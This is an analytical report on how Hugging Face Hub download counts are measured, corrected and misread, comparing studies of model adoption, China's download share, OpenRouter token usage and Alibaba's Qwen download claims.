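The Hub keeps two download totals for each model. "Downloads last month", shown on the model's page, covers the most recent 30 days. The all-time total counts all downloads since the repository was created, and the API returns it only when a request specifies it.

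The 30-day figure can fall while a model is still gaining users. Suppose a model gets 100,000 downloads on its first day and 10,000 each day after. On day 30 the figure is 390,000. On day 31 the launch day drops out of the window and the figure falls to 300,000, although the model got as many downloads as the day before. The all-time total rises from 390,000 to 400,000.

The API gives only the current value of each total, so anyone who wants to know how many downloads a model had in March needs a copy of the numbers saved in March.

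The Hub counts dataset downloads differently from model downloads. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, it treats all the files that one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes as a single download. (An IP address identifies an internet connection, which many people may share.) Cloning a dataset with 12 files therefore counts once, and so does fetching a single data file. One address can add at most roughly 288 downloads a day to a dataset's count, one for each five-minute period. The documentation describes no such limit for models.

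The dataset rule can undercount or overcount. A hundred students sharing one university IP address could count as one download if they all started within five minutes, and one long download could count more than once if it spans several five-minute periods. Hugging Face changed the method in September 2024. Before that, it counted calls to its own dataset-loading function and missed people who fetched files by hand, so download histories that span the change combine two measures.

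### When the all-time totals fell

An all-time download total should never go down. In June 2026, someone running a program that saved these totals every day noticed that several were falling, and posted the figures in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026).

| Model | 8 June | 9 June | 13 June | Change over five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,692,783 | 6,288,488 | 5,999,035 | −10.4% |
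| Qwen3.5-4B | 19,704,972 | 19,329,213 | 18,001,904 | −8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11,183,510 | 11,018,594 | 10,782,371 | −3.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's download count fell by 693,748 over five days, with more than half of the drop in the first day. The true reduction was probably larger, because new requests were presumably still adding to the count during that time. The three models' counts fell by quite different percentages, which rules out a uniform correction to every count.

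A Hugging Face employee replied that it was "a known issue" and that the team was working on it, but did not explain the cause in the thread. Other users had suggested causes including the removal of automated traffic, a change in the counting rules and a fault. The first is at least plausible, since the Hugging Face contributor yjernite, in *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, lists the removal of spam downloads, possibly after the fact, among the things that make the numbers unstable. But staff would be more likely to use the phrase "a known issue" for a fault than for a deliberate clean-up.

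According to the same thread, staff had acknowledged an earlier bug in June 2025, which had stopped both the 30-day and the all-time totals from updating. A tracker that subtracts yesterday's total from today's would have shown no downloads in June 2025 and negative downloads in June 2026. Hugging Face tells researchers that the counts are less reliable for "fine-grained rankings or absolute comparisons".

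### Who can see more than the public

According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, organisations on a paid Team or Enterprise plan can export a table of daily downloads for each of their repositories, going back years. The public API doesn't provide this history, but even the exported table counts requests rather than distinct users.

The second level, an add-on to the more expensive Enterprise Plus plan, is a log with one line per request. Each line gives the time, repository, country and region, type of request, server response and the software that sent the request. It also contains a scrambled user ID if the user was logged in, or a scrambled IP address if not. The scrambling is one-way, so the publisher can see that two requests came from the same account but not whose account it was.

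With such a log, Moonshot could answer most of the questions the public figure leaves open. It could separate HEAD requests from actual transfers, find the accounts that load Kimi K3 hundreds of times a day, and estimate how many distinct users fetched all 96 weight files. It still could not identify those users, and one person who was not logged in would look like several after changing networks. The log also would not cover copies uploaded by others, such as Unsloth's, because each publisher receives data only for its own repositories.

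Organisations that download models see much less. Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* shows administrators how much data each member has downloaded and when they last did so, but not which models. Hugging Face keeps this information for 90 days. To find out whether an employee had downloaded a particular model, a company would have to check its own network records.

Only Hugging Face can compare requests across all publishers. A government that wanted to know which countries were downloading a particular very large model would therefore have to ask Hugging Face or the model's developer.

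### Coding agents

Much of the traffic to the Hub comes from software, some of which now chooses what to fetch. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex write and run programs for a user, and may search the Hub, load models or upload data as they work. In April 2026 Hugging Face's Python client began to label requests made from within these tools, and Hugging Face publishes each tool's share.

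| Tool | Share of agent requests, May 2026 | June 2026 | Share of agent users, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6.4% | 23.9% | 25.4% |
| Codex | 14.1% | 19.8% | 18.5% |
| Cursor's command-line tool | 15.4% | 10.2% | 6.3% |
| Antigravity | 1.7% | 2.7% | 6.4% |
| Unknown | 59.8% | 37.7% | 35.2% |

The June columns give some idea of how people use each tool. Cursor's command-line tool had a larger share of requests than of users, so its average user generated a lot of traffic, while Antigravity had many users who each made few requests. Changes between months are harder to interpret because tools that have not registered with Hugging Face appear as "unknown", which was the largest group in both months. Hugging Face advises against comparing either month with April, when the labels were still being introduced.

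These figures don't show how many counted downloads come from agents, because the percentages are shares of agent traffic only and include searches and uploads as well as requests for model files. Hugging Face puts agent requests at "tens of millions" so far. Qwen3.5-4B alone had nearly 20 million counted downloads in early June, so labelled agents probably account for a small part of the Hub's total downloads.

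However, the labels miss some agent activity. They cover only the Python client, so they miss agents that contact the Hub directly. An agent may also write a test that loads a model by name, which a company's servers then run every night for a year. The client recognises an agent from settings on the machine where the agent is running, so those loads would carry no agent label. Each could still add to the model's download count.

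## Correcting and comparing download counts

A download does not always represent a new user, so researchers correct the Hub's counts before comparing models, companies or countries. Each correction targets one kind of error, but most also exclude some real use.

### Repeated requests and barely used models

Longpre and colleagues, four of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal records, which count at most one download per user, per model, per day. An automated test that adds 6,000 downloads a month to the public count adds only about 30 to the internal count. Someone who downloads a model on ten different days still counts ten times. The researchers kept these repeats because returning on another day is often the best available sign that someone is using a model.

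The correction greatly lowers download counts. After correction, all the downloads in the dataset, from June 2020 to August 2025, total 2.2 billion. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, an analyst's summary of other studies, reports 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for one small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into numbers for search. Outsiders cannot make this correction because the public API gives only totals.

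Longpre and colleagues exclude models with fewer than 200 downloads, many of which have no users beyond their developer and a few automated processes. This removes 55 percent of the Hub's models but only 2.4 percent of its downloads, an average of about 50 downloads per excluded model. The exclusion hardly changes any company's share of downloads, but it greatly affects any claim about the typical model.

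### Old models that software keeps loading

The daily limit does little to correct the count for a model that thousands of machines download every day without really using it. vLLM's automated tests, for example, download OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model that Meta released in 2022. It is small and loads quickly, which makes it convenient for checking that vLLM works, but hardly anyone uses it for anything else.

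To remove this traffic, Longpre and colleagues count a download only if it happens within a year of the model's creation. Under this rolling window, OPT-125M's downloads stopped counting in 2023. When they repeated the analysis with no window, old search and classification models made up a large share of downloads even in recent years. A six-month window showed the same main trends, but sharper.

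The window also excludes downloads that reflect real use. A company may run the same search model for years because it works and replacing it would be a nuisance. theCUBE Research gives all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as an example, and argues that such models are the ones businesses depend on. Longpre and colleagues attribute many downloads of old models to outdated software. Download counts can't distinguish these explanations, because a search model in a working product and a model in a forgotten test produce the same requests. The window therefore works well for studying which models people are now adopting, but poorly for studying which ones they run.

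It also works badly for the oldest models, because the Hub gives March 2022 as the creation date of everything published before then. That may be why Google's BERT, from 2018, still comes second in the corrected all-time ranking.

### Sudden spikes

Lambert and Brand have no data on individual users, so they look for days with implausibly many downloads. Their test uses the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of a set of values. If a model gets between 8,000 and 12,000 downloads on the middle half of its days, the interquartile range is 4,000. In the usual form of the test, a factor of 2.5 puts the limit at 12,000 + 2.5 × 4,000 = 22,000, and any day above that is an outlier.

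This limit catches a counter that goes wrong for a day. It may also catch a genuine rush of downloads after a launch, and it misses a test that runs at the same rate every day, because steady traffic raises the limit.

Lambert and Brand filtered the download history they obtained from Hugging Face, which runs to 10 July 2025, but not the later downloads they added from their own daily records. They report that downloads grew sixfold, from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. The real growth was probably smaller, because the first figure is filtered and most of the second is not.

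### Copies and their originals

When someone downloads Unsloth's compressed copy of Kimi K3, the download can count for Unsloth or for Moonshot, the original developer. Longpre and colleagues count downloads both ways in different parts of their study. To credit the original developer, they follow the base-model links back from each copy until they reach a model with no known parent. If a model lists several parents, they follow the first. If a copy lists none, they credit the download to whoever uploaded it.

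Crediting downloads to the uploader shows who distributes models, and crediting them to the original developer shows whose work people are using. Even the second method probably gives original developers too little credit, because many of the links from uploaded models to their original developers are missing.

The choice matters because converters are now very popular. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models for personal computers, had 16.4 percent of all downloads, more than any company.

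### The Relative Adoption Metric

Even a corrected count is hard to interpret on its own. Two million downloads would be ordinary for a small model that came out two years ago and remarkable for a very large one that came out last month. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) compares each model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM(m,t) = D(m,t) / C10(b,t)

Here D(m,t) is the number of downloads model m has had in the t days since its release. The cut-off, C10(b,t), is the number of downloads that the tenth most downloaded model in m's size class, b, had at the same age. The comparison models come from a list of twenty leading models in each class. There are seven classes, the top two being 100 to 250 billion parameters and above 250 billion, and seven ages, from 7 to 365 days.

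Lambert and Brand use the tenth most successful model in each size class rather than the average because a few hits can distort an average. In the class from 1 to 5 billion parameters, one hit can raise the average to about ten times the median. Their standard is also high, since a model must keep pace with that tenth model to score 1, so a score of 0.5 is not a poor result.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B had 751,000 downloads after 14 days, when the cut-off for its class was 84,000, so it scored 8.9. After 30 days it had 2.4 million downloads against a cut-off of 500,000, a score of 4.8. Its score fell by nearly half even though its downloads more than tripled, because the cut-off rose about sixfold.

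For very large models the scores vary much more. The table compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Z.ai's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Model | Size class | Downloads at 30 days | Score | Downloads at 90 days | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100–250 billion | 2.7 million | 13.1 | 10.3 million | 21.7 |
| GLM-5 | Above 250 billion | 4.4 million | 20.2 | 8.1 million | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Above 250 billion | 114,000 | 0.52 | 648,000 | 0.59 |

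GLM-5 had the better first month, but gpt-oss-120b's downloads held up better afterwards. Part of the change in their scores comes from the cut-offs, which one can calculate by dividing downloads by score. In GLM-5's class the cut-off rose from 218,000 at 30 days to 1.09 million at 90 days, while in gpt-oss-120b's class it was about 475,000 at both 60 and 90 days. A cut-off can stay flat because fewer models are old enough to include at each later age, and if that lowers the raw cut-off, Lambert and Brand keep the earlier, higher one.

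DeepSeek-V3.2 had 648,000 downloads after 90 days, and Lambert and Brand conclude that it underperformed. Yet their list of lifetime totals gives it 16 million by 23 May 2026, less than six months after its release, making it the fourth most downloaded model in the top class. Either its downloads surged after day 90, perhaps through automated loading, or the two figures cover different sets of files. Until someone explains the gap, V3.2's low score is weak evidence that few people wanted it.

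RAM does not remove automated requests. It relies on similar models attracting similar amounts of them, which is not always true. Lambert and Brand note that programmers may test their software on a model because its design is new. The calculation may also be inconsistent. Lambert and Brand score a model by adding up the downloads of all the formats its developer published, but their lists of leading models include some formats separately, such as GLM-5-FP8, an 8-bit version. If the cut-offs come from those separate entries, a model published in several formats gets too high a score.

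### Why estimates of China's share disagree

Three studies of the same platform put China's share of downloads at 17.1, 41 and 56 percent. The 17.1 percent comes from Longpre and colleagues. The 41 percent comes from Hugging Face's spring report on open models (2026), whose four authors also worked on the Longpre study. The 56 percent is calculated from Lambert and Brand's figures, which give Chinese models 1.15 billion of 2.04 billion downloads.

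| | Longpre and colleagues | Hugging Face | Lambert and Brand |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's share | 17.1% | 41% | 56% |
| Models | All kinds, with at least 200 downloads | Not stated | About 1,500 language models |
| Period | Models created August 2024 to August 2025 | Year to March 2026 | November 2023 to March 2026 |
| Repeated requests | One per user, model and day | Not stated | All count, except spikes before July 2025 |
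| Individuals and international groups | Separate categories, with 57.6% of downloads | Not stated | No separate category |

Much of the gap comes from which models each study includes. Longpre and colleagues count all models on the Hub, including image generators, speech recognisers and search models. Text-generating models made up only about a fifth of 2025 downloads among the popular models they examined in detail. Lambert and Brand count only text-generating models, the kind for which Alibaba and DeepSeek are best known.

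The treatment of individuals and international groups has just as large an effect. Longpre and colleagues assign models to countries by the headquarters of the organisation that uploaded them. They assign no country to individuals, to protect their privacy, or to groups that exist mainly online. This leaves only 42.4 percent of downloads assigned to any country. China's 17.1 percent of all downloads is 40 percent of that, very close to Hugging Face's figure of 41 percent. Leaving out downloads with no country would be enough to account for nearly all of the gap between the two figures, but the match could be a coincidence, since the periods differ and Hugging Face does not explain its method.

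Their national ranking also attributes downloads to uploaders rather than original developers. If lmstudio-community converts a Qwen model, downloads of that version count as international rather than Chinese. Tracing converted models back to their originals would probably raise China's share, though it would raise America's too.

The period a count covers matters because China's share rose quickly. In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese models had 29 percent of all downloads up to March 2025, 56 percent of all downloads up to March 2026, and 62 percent of those made in the year between. Longpre and colleagues' data end in August 2025, so they leave out half of that year.

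Counting each user once a day changes which Chinese company comes first. Longpre and colleagues, who count this way, found that DeepSeek had 9.6 percent of downloads among the recent models in their study and Qwen had 4.6 percent. Lambert and Brand's raw count puts Qwen far ahead, with 325 million downloads in September 2025, when DeepSeek still had fewer than 128 million. The raw count probably favours Qwen because it publishes many small models, which programmers like to use in automated tests. Some of the difference also comes from older Qwen models, which only Lambert and Brand include.

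China is ahead of the United States in all three studies, by very different margins. In Longpre and colleagues' figures the lead is only 17.1 to 15.8 percent, and it disappears if one counts models of every age. Since 2020, American organisations have had 27.5 percent of downloads and Chinese ones 6.3 percent, even with the one-year window. The claim that China leads in downloads is therefore safe for recent language models but not for the Hub as a whole.

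### Lambert and Brand's two totals

Lambert and Brand also say that the models they track had "over 3 billion" downloads in the same period, about a billion more than the 2.04 billion in their regional comparison. They do not explain the difference. Models from outside the United States, China and Europe probably do not account for it, because none is among the ten most downloaded in any size class.

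The outlier filter is a more likely explanation for the difference. The regional figures use filtered history, while the larger total may add up the Hub's all-time counts, including spikes. Meta's Llama models can be used for a rough check. In the regional data, the Llama family had 476 million downloads by March 2026 and was gaining about 25 million a month, so it should have reached roughly 545 million by 23 May. But the sixteen Llama models in the lists of lifetime totals had a combined 537 million on that date. That would leave only 8 million for all the other Llama models, several of which are popular. The lifetime totals therefore probably include downloads that the filter removed. Lambert and Brand may also have calculated the larger total at a later date, when every model had more downloads.

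The missing billion downloads could change China's share considerably. It would be 38 percent instead of 56 if none of them were of Chinese models, and 70 percent if all of them were. If the filter is responsible, the share is probably closer to 38 percent than to 70, because the filter applied only to years when American and European models were mostly ahead.

### Downloads by model size

Models with more than 100 billion parameters account for about 1 percent of all-time downloads, and models with fewer than 1 billion account for 83 percent, according to theCUBE Research. These shares cover only repositories that declare a parameter count. theCUBE Research does not name the studies it summarises, but its repository counts match those in Hugging Face's mid-year report, which is probably the source.

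The difference looks much smaller in Hugging Face's spring report. According to the report, which cites the RAM data, a typical leading model with 1 to 9 billion parameters is downloaded only about four times as often as a leading model with more than 100 billion.

Both can be true, because the first comparison adds up every model in a class and the second covers only a few successful ones. Most of the 83 percent goes to small models for search and classification, which Lambert and Brand leave out. In seven months, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 13 times as many downloads as the ten leading models above 250 billion parameters have had in their lifetimes. Developers also publish far more small models than large ones.

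The "four times" figure depends heavily on the age at which models are compared, as the cut-offs behind RAM show. Lambert and Brand state some of these cut-offs, and the rest can be calculated by dividing downloads by scores.

| Days since release | 1–5 billion parameters | 100–250 billion | Above 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24,000 | 22,000 | 61,000 |
| 30 | 500,000 | 207,000 | 218,000 |
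| 90 | 3.4 million | 475,000 | 1.1 million |
| 180 | 9.3 million | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |

In the first week, the tenth-ranked model above 250 billion parameters gets more than twice as many downloads as the tenth-ranked small model. Big releases attract attention, and many people download the files to look at them. After a month the small model is well ahead, and after six months it has nearly nine times as many downloads. By then companies have built small models into products and programmers have built them into tests. The public count does not show how many downloads come from each use.

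Removing automated traffic from download counts raises large models' share, because most of that traffic goes to small or old models. In Longpre and colleagues' corrected data, DeepSeek's R1 and V3 together had 3.8 percent of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, almost four times the share that theCUBE Research gives for all models above 100 billion parameters.

A few very large models can also greatly raise the average size of downloaded models. The mean rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, which is still small enough to run on a laptop. R1 has 671 billion parameters and made up 2.8 percent of downloads among recent models, which is enough to add 19 billion parameters to an average.

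Different companies lead at different model sizes. In Lambert and Brand's data, Qwen has 44 percent of downloads for models below 10 billion parameters, and DeepSeek has 47 percent for models above 250 billion. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, an earlier update of the same data, found that four DeepSeek models, two versions each of V3 and R1, had far more downloads than all of Qwen's large models.

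### How concentrated downloads are

Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Many models were on the list in more than one week, so the combined list had 2,875 different models, which together had 49.6 percent of all downloads. Hugging Face's spring report attributes that 49.6 percent to just 200 models. This looks like a mistake, and it makes downloads on the Hub seem far more concentrated than the study found.

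theCUBE Research reports even greater concentration in 2026, with 1.5 percent of repositories taking 99.2 percent of downloads and 85.6 percent of models having fewer than 200. The last figure is hard to square with the earlier study. Out of 2.96 million repositories, it would leave about 426,000 with 200 downloads or more, but Longpre and colleagues had already found 851,000 a year before, using a stricter count. The two sources must define either models or downloads differently.

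Longpre and colleagues track concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Two developers with half the downloads each would score 0.5, and ten with a tenth each would score 0.1. The index for developers fell steeply until 2024. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60 percent of downloads before late 2022. Then thousands of hobbyists began publishing their own versions of image generators, and the share of downloads held by developers outside the top twenty rose from about 20 percent to more than half. Concentration rose again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew.

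### How long interest lasts

Hugging Face's spring report also states that engagement with a model lasts about six weeks on average. The number comes from *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025), which measured comments and proposed changes on model pages, not downloads. The paper covers 1.12 million models, with data from May 2022 to December 2024. Only 8.5 percent of the models had any such activity, and it lasted 43.5 days on average.

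Many comments came from people who had hit a technical problem while trying to run a model. Someone who solves the problem may use the model for years without commenting again. Choksi and colleagues also found that the more people had commented on a model, the more steeply activity tended to decline. The groups they followed, such as people running models on Apple computers, moved on to discussing each new release.

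Downloads follow no such regular pattern. The table gives average downloads per day for four very large models, calculated from Lambert and Brand's totals.

| Model | Days 1–30 | Days 31–60 | Days 61–90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 90,000 | 127,000 | 127,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47,000 | 140,000 | 160,000 |
| GLM-5 | 147,000 | 73,000 | 50,000 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 8,200 | 2,600 | 1,600 |

Daily downloads of MiniMax M2.1 fell about as quickly as the six-week figure would suggest. GLM-5's fell by two thirds but were still at 50,000 in its third month, while Kimi K2.5's more than tripled. Over longer periods, attention and downloads are barely related. theCUBE Research compared the 25 models with the most downloads in 2026 with the 25 that users had "liked" most on the Hub. Only one model was on both lists, and none of the 25 most downloaded had come out that year.

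## What download counts show and do not show

Governments already collect the Hub's figures. The OECD's AI observatory, which publishes statistics for policymakers, retrieves data through the Hub's API, including numbers of downloads, according to its methodological note *Hugging Face*. Officials will probably want to know how many people use a model, in which country, for what, and whether any of them are doing harm with it. Download counts show none of this. They are much better at showing which new models developers want to look at.

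### What developers try first

Developers have to download a new model's files to examine it on their own machines, so downloads in the first week or two are a fair sign of interest. On 4 September 2026, Z.ai published GLM-5.3 and another developer, IFM, published the 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon. About a week later, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* listed 410,100 downloads for GLM-5.3 and 1,200 for K2-Horizon. Trackers and other automated visitors check every new model and would have added similar numbers to both, so a gap of more than 300 to 1 must mostly come from developers' choices.

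Download counts exclude people who try a model through a paid interface. That was the only way to try Kimi K3 for the first eleven days, and it is still far easier than downloading 1.56 TB to send one test prompt.

Users can also "like" a model on the Hub. They must log in and can like each model only once, so automated tests don't raise the count. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the small search model with 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, has 5,156 likes, according to 华尔街见闻's account of Hugging Face's summer report. That is about 300,000 downloads per like, compared with about 60 for Kimi K3. The comparison is a little unfair, because K3 had just come out, while other people's software has been loading the search model for years. But the difference helps explain why only one model was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded of 2026. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date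 from 2022, and some may be older, given how the Hub dates early repositories.

In *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face ranks developers by downloads rather than likes, partly because likes favour organisations with a publicity department. That objection is reasonable, but the ranking also assumes that heavily downloaded models are the ones people use in practice, which is much less sound. OPT-125M is a counterexample because vLLM's automated tests load it repeatedly.

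### How many people use a model

The number of downloads can be higher or lower than the number of users, because automated tests can download a model repeatedly and a company can serve many people from one copy. The payments company Stripe, for example, handles 50 million requests a day with open models on its own servers, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026) ("Chinese AI holds the top places, with a threefold gap to American AI: where open models stand, according to Mozilla's report"). If Stripe downloaded each model once, the Hub would count about as many downloads as for one hobbyist who tried the same models.

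Users may also download a model repeatedly to make it look popular, according to the website AI World. The site recommends the corrected figures from Longpre and colleagues, which count each user once per model per day, not only once as the site says. Even an accurate count of distinct downloaders would leave out people who use a model through someone else's product.

### How much work a model does

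Downloads are an even worse guide to how much computation a model performs. The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has about 23 million parameters. Kimi K3 does roughly 4,500 times as much arithmetic per token, by the rule of two operations per active parameter. A thousand downloads of each could therefore represent very different amounts of computation, or none if nobody ran the files.

In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman looked at the 3,000 models with the most downloads in the previous 30 days. He concluded that a few very popular models justify dedicated computer systems, while thousands of less predictable ones suit shared capacity. That may well be right, but download counts are weak evidence for it, because a model that thousands of test scripts download every night and then delete needs hardly any hardware.

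The best public evidence of how much models are used comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that records how many tokens each model processes for its customers. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures for the ten most used open models in each month. The table compares the January 2026 shares with downloads from the Hub.

| Developer | Downloads on the Hub | Share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter, January 2026 |
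|---|---|---|
| Meta (all Llama models) | 476 million by March 2026 | 0 |
| DeepSeek (all models) | 128 million by January 2026 | 31.1% |
| Xiaomi (MiMo-V2-Flash only) | At most 3.8 million by 23 May 2026 | 27.2% |

Xiaomi published MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, in December 2025. Within about a month, its share of the tokens rose from zero to more than a quarter. It is missing from Lambert and Brand's list of the ten most downloaded models above 250 billion parameters, so it must have had fewer downloads than the tenth model, which had 3.8 million. Download counts on the Hub alone would not have shown that it was one of the most heavily used open models of the winter.

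DeepSeek earned its share with very few models. V3 and R1 alone took up to 75.6 percent of the tokens in June 2025. Meta moved the other way, from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by that August, while its Llama models went on gaining about 25 million downloads a month. (Zero here means that no Llama model made the monthly top ten. Some people were surely still using them.)

The mismatch continued into the summer. @IT, drawing on Mozilla's report, lists the models with the most tokens on OpenRouter in June 2026.

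| Model | Developer | Tokens in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 18.4 trillion |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 14.9 trillion |
| Hy3 preview | Tencent | 14.8 trillion |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 14.3 trillion |
| Owl Alpha | Meituan | 11.0 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | Anthropic | 9.0 trillion |

No Qwen model appears, although Qwen had far more downloads than any other family. "Owl Alpha" was an alias for Meituan's LongCat-2.0, but this was not public until 30 June. Before then, its users could not have matched its tokens to a repository on the Hub.

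Token counts are also an imperfect measure of work. A coding agent resends much of the conversation at every step, so one programmer can use millions of tokens in an afternoon. A model that reasons at length also uses more tokens than one that answers briefly, even when both reach the same answer.

### Who uses OpenRouter

OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to switch easily between models, so they are not a representative sample of model users. A company that has settled on DeepSeek can buy access directly from DeepSeek, and a company that runs the model on its own machines doesn't need a marketplace. People who run small models on a laptop hardly need one either. OpenRouter's figures therefore overrepresent large models, new models and models that people are still trying out.

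Xiaomi let people use MiMo-V2-Flash for free at first, which must account for some of its sudden rise. Developers who pick a free model for an experiment may drop it when the offer ends.

The top-ten limit also distorts the results. A developer with one very popular model gets full credit for it, but a developer whose customers are spread over eight middling models may not appear at all. Alibaba publishes models of every size, so the limit probably undercounts Qwen more than DeepSeek.

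Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter for their study because, they argued, it offers a limited selection of models to a limited group of users, and its figures are skewed towards models with no paid interface elsewhere. They regard the Hub's download counts, once corrected for repeats and old models, as by far the most reliable measure of adoption. They are not neutral, since some of them work at Hugging Face, but their description of OpenRouter's users seems accurate.

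Lambert and Brand acknowledge the faults in both sources but are less concerned about them, reporting that "all available usage data is strongly correlated" with downloads from the Hub. They publish no correlation coefficient, so readers have to judge from the trends. The trends agree when models are grouped by country. Chinese models had 62 percent of downloads in the year to March 2026, 70 percent of new derivatives in February 2026 and 72.7 percent of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026. They do not agree when models are grouped by developer, as the figures for Meta, DeepSeek and Xiaomi show. Lambert and Brand themselves point out that Qwen leads in downloads while DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter.

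Longpre and colleagues' claim of a strong correlation is fair for the rise of Chinese models, but it is not a reliable guide to how much people use a particular model. They are right that OpenRouter's users are unrepresentative, but that doesn't make downloads a better measure of how much work a model does. Even after filtering, downloads count requests for files rather than tokens.

### Copies and uses the Hub cannot count

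The Hub is only one way to obtain a model. Alibaba's ModelScope is another, and it matters most in China, where Hugging Face has been blocked since 2023. Cloud companies keep their own copies of popular models, so a customer who runs one there may never contact the Hub. Large firms and inference providers also copy models to private storage, and the inference providers then sell access to thousands of customers who never download the model.

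All of this lowers the count especially for very large models, because most people use them through a provider. Automated tests raise the count for small models by downloading them repeatedly. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, slightly more than all models from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Models above 70 billion parameters accounted for only 3 percent of the Hub's downloads in 2026, 华尔街见闻 reports. Yet at least three of the five leading models on OpenRouter in June were much larger: DeepSeek V4 Flash and Hy3, with nearly 300 billion parameters each, and LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion. The two sources are biased in opposite directions, and the true share of use presumably lies in the very wide range between them.

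The bias also affects comparisons between companies, because they publish different sizes of model.

| Developer | Share of its 2026 downloads that went to models above 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | Nearly all |
| Moonshot AI | 88% |
| DeepSeek | 55% |
| Z.ai | 39% |
| NVIDIA | 14% |
| Meta | 9% |
| Google, Microsoft, IBM | Almost none |

Ranking these companies by downloads understates the use of Moonshot's and MiniMax's models the most and Google's the least. Nobody can apply a standard correction, because nobody outside the providers knows how many people each copy serves.

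### Country, purpose and misuse

News reports often give China's share of model downloads. This is the share that goes to models from developers headquartered in China, wherever people download or use them. An American company that downloads Qwen adds to China's share. Even the request logs that some publishers can buy are a poor guide to location, because a request from a server in Virginia may serve a company in Brazil. The effects of bans are also hard to trace in the data. According to @IT, at least eight jurisdictions have restricted hosted AI services, yet companies that forbid their staff to use such a service still run the same model's weights on their own machines.

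Download counts also don't show why a model was downloaded. A developer may want to build a product, test a program, compare two models or keep a copy, and the count includes all of these alike. Surveys are more useful here. Mozilla and the research company SlashData surveyed developers who were adding AI features to applications, and found that 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that 51 percent of those who used open models got them into production, compared with 63 percent for closed models. Multiplying these figures shows that although more developers used open models, slightly more had a closed model in production, at about 45 percent of all the developers compared with 40 percent for open models.

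Download counts are least useful for measuring misuse. A criminal needs only one copy, which may come from another platform, a friend or a derivative under a different name. An inference provider may also sell access without vetting customers. A model with a few hundred downloads could therefore have more malicious users than one with ten million. Request logs would show that an account downloaded every weight file, but not what its owner did afterwards. Investigators have to look for evidence of misuse in fraud reports, hacked systems or the records of inference providers.

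Popularity still has some bearing on harm, because a security flaw in a widely used model exposes more products. But Stripe's millions of daily requests would matter more in estimating that exposure than almost anything in the Hub's download count.

### Alibaba's three billion downloads

Download counts can easily change meaning as people repeat them, as Alibaba's claim about Qwen shows. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026), published by Bloomberg on 15 August, reported that Alibaba's models had passed 3 billion downloads "in the past six months", citing an emailed company statement. The article compared this figure with 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta, which Hugging Face had published the day before.

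Hugging Face had also published a figure for Qwen, and it was 2,045 million for 2026 so far, or 2,061 million with every repository included. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* pointed out the discrepancy and described Alibaba's number as about a third larger. It is actually 47 percent larger. (Hugging Face's number is about a third smaller, which is probably where the slip came from.)

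The two figures seem to cover different things. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade-promotion council, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms, including ModelScope. An earlier figure makes a cumulative total more likely than Bloomberg's six-month one. In January 2026 the Qwen team claimed 700 million downloads on the Hub to date, according to Inc. Russia, which cited the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Adding Hugging Face's 2,045 million gives about 2.75 billion, which is slightly too high because both figures include part of January. That leaves roughly 250 million for all other platforms and any days in August missing from Hugging Face's figure. On Bloomberg's reading, Alibaba would have needed close to a billion downloads outside Hugging Face in half a year.

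The cumulative reading also has a weakness, because 250 million looks low for ModelScope and everything else over three years. A breakdown by platform would settle the question. Either way, the 3 billion should not be compared with Google's and Meta's figures, which cover one platform and part of one year. Qwen had 4.9 times as many downloads as Google on the Hub in 2026, but using Alibaba's figure raises the ratio to 7.2.

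The error grew as others repeated the story. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* attributes the figure of 3 billion downloads in six months to Hugging Face itself. It also explains well that the number of downloads is not the number of users.

Alibaba also claimed more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, while Hugging Face counted 151,448 on the Hub. Qwen ranks first by all of these counts, so its lead does not depend on Alibaba's larger figures.

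### DeepSeek's growth in 2025

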